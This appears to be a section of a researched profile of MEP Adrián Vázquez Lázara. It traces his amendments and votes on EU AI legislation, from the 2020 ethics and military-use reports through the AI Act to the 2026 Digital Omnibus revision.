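Even if the 20 were voting against suing, some of them may still have wanted the directive and thought this was a bad case to bring. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported that opposition from the centre-right was decisive, but that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. That lawsuit concerned the Commission's withdrawal of a bill on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that companies must use to comply with a technical standard.

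His group's position cannot settle the question either, because Voss, the directive's most prominent defender, also belonged to the EPP. That afternoon, the committee discussed the simplification of EU law with Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection. The minutes list Vázquez Lázara among the speakers but do not record what he said.

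## What part did he play in the 2020 ethics and intellectual property reports and in the AI Act?

Vázquez Lázara signed 134 amendments to Parliament's 2020 report on AI ethics. They would have limited new duties to high-risk technologies on a published list and asked governments to take great care with AI in courts and policing. His part in the AI Act was smaller. He chaired the Legal Affairs Committee while Axel Voss drafted its opinion on the Act, and he voted for that opinion. In 2026 he was the EPP's shadow rapporteur for the committee's opinion on revising the Act.

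### The ethics report

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, was the rapporteur for the ethics report. Like the liability report, it asked the Commission to propose a law and attached a draft. Its draft set duties that applied before any harm occurred, which makes it a closer forerunner of the AI Act than the liability draft. It covered artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies in general. National authorities would assess technologies to decide which were high-risk, and a new European agency for AI would coordinate their work.

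The amendments in Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)* replaced those assessments with a list. A technology was high-risk only if people used it in a sector where one could expect significant risks to safety or fundamental rights, such as healthcare, transport, energy or finance, and in a way that made those risks likely. A hospital's scan-reading software would probably meet both conditions, while its appointment-booking software would meet only the first. The Commission had proposed this test in very similar words in its February 2020 white paper on AI.

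The Commission would draw up an exhaustive list of the technologies that met the test and review it every six months if necessary. A start-up could then check whether the law applied to it without waiting for a national authority, which might decide differently from one in another country. However, changes to the list would take effect six months after the Commission adopted them, so a dangerous product that appeared just after a review could escape the law for about a year.

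García del Blanco's draft repeated Parliament's call for a new European agency. The signatories wanted the Commission to assess whether any European body was necessary and to explore giving the job to an existing one. They suggested the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection supervisor or the European Ombudsman.

They also added a right to redress for anyone harmed by a high-risk technology's decision. The freelancer wrongly labelled a fraudster could have relied on it, but only if the system that labelled her was on the list. The clause does not specify who would pay her or whether she would have to prove fault, so it would have been little use without a liability law.

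The signatories were stricter with governments than with companies. They called the benefits of AI in official decisions "unquestionable" but warned of mass surveillance, predictive policing and breaches of due process. They wanted authorities to use "the utmost precaution" with technology that can replace official decisions, especially in justice and law enforcement. A government would need thorough evidence that a system was trustworthy, and a human check where fundamental freedoms were at stake. It would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

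Parliament adopted the ethics resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The signatories got much of what they wanted, but not the strict limit to high-risk technologies. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the text the committee sent to plenary, says the framework would apply "in particular" to high-risk technologies, which leaves room for duties on others. Parliament did attach an exhaustive list, but of sectors and uses instead of technologies. It dropped the call for a new agency and left coordination to the Commission and any EU bodies chosen later. The summary in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) includes a right to redress and a European certificate of ethical compliance for high-risk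 systems that pass a mandatory assessment. The signatories had wanted the Commission only to explore a certificate.

Some of their wording survived. One amendment called for any legislation to respect necessity and proportionality, then confined the framework to high-risk technologies. The final text has the first part almost word for word, in a separate paragraph without the limit. The negotiators evidently worked from this amendment or a very similar one. On the day of the committee vote, Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* said that the group had "strongly supported" the risk-based approach and that the rapporteur had adopted it. The limit to high-risk technologies was therefore a group position, whatever Vázquez Lázara himself thought of it.

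### Weapons, judges and authorship

Vázquez Lázara also signed amendments to a report on military and state uses of AI, which stated Parliament's position without requesting a law. Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)* dates them to 15 September 2020. One stated that all military uses of AI must remain under "meaningful human control", so that a person could correct or halt a system at any time and disable it if it behaved unexpectedly. Another welcomed the fact that the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, does not finance lethal autonomous weapons without such control. None of the 15 called for a ban on those weapons.

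The signatories accepted that AI could help judges reach decisions faster, but insisted that the final decision "must always lie with a human". They also wanted people to be able to contest an official decision based largely on an AI system's output. Another amendment proposed effective human oversight of "any type of AI systems" that could bias official decisions against citizens. That went further than the ethics amendments, which tied most safeguards to the high-risk list.

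He had a more direct role in the committee's opinion on AI in criminal law and its use by police and courts. Parltrack's *4 Shadow opinions of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA* lists him as a shadow rapporteur for that opinion. The rapporteur was the Bulgarian conservative Angel Dzhambazki.

Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of Renew Europe, drafted the report on intellectual property. He distinguished works people make with the help of AI, for which he thought existing law adequate, from works AI generates on its own. He opposed giving AI legal personality, so a program could not own the rights to what it produced. In its summary, Renew Europe said that works AI generates on its own should be eligible for protection. The resolution itself left more doubt about this, because copyright depends on a human author's originality. Parliament adopted the resolution by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions.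 Vázquez Lázara appears to have tabled no amendments to it.

### The committee's opinion on the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The committees on the internal market and on civil liberties led Parliament's work, but the Legal Affairs Committee had exclusive competence for four articles, which Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023) lists. These articles covered the information that suppliers of high-risk systems give to users, human oversight of those systems, transparency rules for systems such as chatbots, and voluntary codes of conduct. Under Parliament's rules, the lead committees had to accept the Legal Affairs Committee's amendments to these articles without a vote but could ignore its other amendments.

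The committee adopted the opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1. Vázquez Lázara voted for it, and Cornelia Ernst of the Left group cast the only vote against. He was chair at the time but does not appear to have been Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur.

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains 154 amendments. The committee wanted the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the training, support and authority to do the job. But it also made the oversight rules more practical for companies. The Commission had wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limits, while the committee asked only that they understand them sufficiently. It required a stop button that halts the system in a safe state, except where human interference would increase the risk.

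The committee also proposed a duty of "AI literacy", under which companies that supply or use AI would have to make sure their staff knew enough about it, including the harm it could cause. A similar duty became Article 4 of the final Act. Four years after its proposal, the committee had to decide whether to defend that article.

The opinion added a right for people affected by AI to complain to a public authority, which would have six months to decide, and a right to an explanation. If a company refused the freelancer a contract because of a fraud score, it would have to tell her what part the AI system played, the main parameters of the decision and the data used. That information could also help her prove fault in court. The right covered every AI system within the scope of the Act, not only high-risk ones, so in this respect Vázquez Lázara voted for something broader than the 2020 amendments.

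The committee wanted to exempt research and testing before a product reached the market, as well as open-source AI until someone put it into service or charged for it. It also wanted to exempt systems used only between businesses from the high-risk rules if they posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) highlighted the exemptions for research and for business-to-business systems. The final Act exempts research but has no general exemption for business-to-business systems.

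In one puzzling amendment, the committee deleted the clause that kept purely military AI outside the Act and gave no reason. If the deletion was deliberate, it would have brought military systems under a law written mainly for civilian products. The final Act excludes them.

### His support for the Act, and the ideas that returned

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported. In March 2024 it approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which also lists the votes by name. The totals do not show how Vázquez Lázara voted, but he publicly praised the Act that month.

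Vázquez Lázara spoke about the Act at a forum he hosted in Parliament. The Diplomat in Spain, a news site, paraphrased his remarks. He called the Act pioneering and said that Europe was setting world standards. He said the law would need regular updates as the technology changed, but that a solid starting point was crucial. He acknowledged that AI carried risks but also saw countless possibilities in it, and he warned that Europe must not fall behind in innovation and competitiveness. He also described the agreement between political groups as a success.

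María Emilia Adán, head of Spain's association of property and company registrars, also spoke and urged the audience to focus on liability for harm caused by autonomous AI tools. The report contains no comment on liability from Vázquez Lázara, although his committee was then responsible for the AI Liability Directive.

Several ideas from the 2020 ethics amendments are also in the Act.

| | Amendments he signed in 2020 | Parliament's 2020 resolution | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
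|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Those who develop, deploy or use high-risk technologies | Mainly the same, with room for duties on others | Mainly suppliers and users of high-risk systems, but with bans and transparency rules that reach further |
| What counts as high-risk | An exhaustive list of technologies, reviewed every six months if necessary | An exhaustive list of sectors and uses | A list of uses, which the Commission reviews every year, plus AI in certain regulated products |
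| EU oversight | Possibly an existing EU body | The Commission or other EU bodies | A new AI Office inside the Commission |
| Rights of people affected | Redress for damage | Redress | A complaint to an authority and an explanation of some decisions, but no right to compensation |

The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of the high-risk systems it lists. Its recitals state that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decisions.

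None of this can be credited to Vázquez Lázara. The Commission had published its risk-based approach before he signed anything, the 2020 resolution was not binding, and hundreds of members and 27 governments worked on the Act afterwards. The Act also departs from the amendments on their central point by applying some duties to systems that are not high-risk. For example, a company that runs a simple chatbot must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine.

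### The 2026 revision

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package meant to help businesses innovate, grow and save on administrative costs, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The same two committees led Parliament's work on the proposal. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted Sergey Lagodinsky's opinion on 24 February 2026 by 18 votes to 6, and Vázquez Lázara voted in favour. All six opponents belonged to the European Conservatives and Reformists or the Patriots for Europe, two groups to the right of the EPP.

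The opinion, which the European Parliament (2026) printed with the lead committees' report, defended several safeguards. The Commission wanted the start date for the high-risk rules to depend on its own decision that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case it made no decision. The Legal Affairs Committee removed that condition. It also rejected extra time for older systems to start marking AI-generated content, and it kept the duty to register systems that fall within the Act's list of high-risk uses but that their suppliers consider harmless. It proposed a ban on AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

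But in some respects the committee offered businesses more relief than the Commission had. Firms with fewer than ten employees would get another 24 months to comply with the high-risk rules, and many of the tools they built for internal use would be exempt from the main duties. AI used only inside a corporate group, with no effect on outsiders, would fall outside most of the Act.

The opinion's most far-reaching change was that a system on the list of high-risk uses could escape the high-risk rules if its supplier ensured "meaningful human intervention or review". For example, if a manager reviewed every ranking produced by software that ranks job applicants, the supplier could argue that the system was no longer high-risk and so did not have to meet the standards for data quality, documentation and accuracy. A human check was an additional safeguard for high-risk systems in the 2020 ethics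 amendments, but under the opinion it could replace the other safeguards. Much would depend on how courts interpreted "meaningful".

The opinion also contradicts itself, probably because the committee combined demands from different groups. One recital says the revision should not change the Act's scope, classification or timetable, but several amendments do. On AI literacy, a recital says companies should keep some obligation to train their staff, but the operative article only requires the Commission and governments to support them.

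None of the amendments carries a member's name. Vázquez Lázara's profile on the European Parliament website lists the opinion among his work as shadow rapporteur but lists no amendments of his own. The relief for business would fit his group's priorities, but that does not show that he proposed it. His vote does not show that he liked every clause either, since he was voting on the whole package.

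Parliament approved the final law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) sets out the main changes. The high-risk rules now start on fixed dates, as the Legal Affairs Committee had wanted. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Suppliers of older systems got extra time to mark AI-generated content, but only until 2 December 2026, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

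Small firms got simpler paperwork and lower fines, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*. Neither law firm mentions the exemption or the extra 24 months for the smallest companies.

The final text kept the ban on sexual images made without consent but narrowed it. The Legal Affairs Committee's wording covered any system that "can generate" such images, which could have included ordinary image generators that users misuse. The final ban applies to systems built for that purpose or lacking appropriate safeguards. This is closer to the wording of the lead committees, which had already proposed an exception for suppliers with effective safety measures. The final wording on AI literacy is also closer to theirs. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge.
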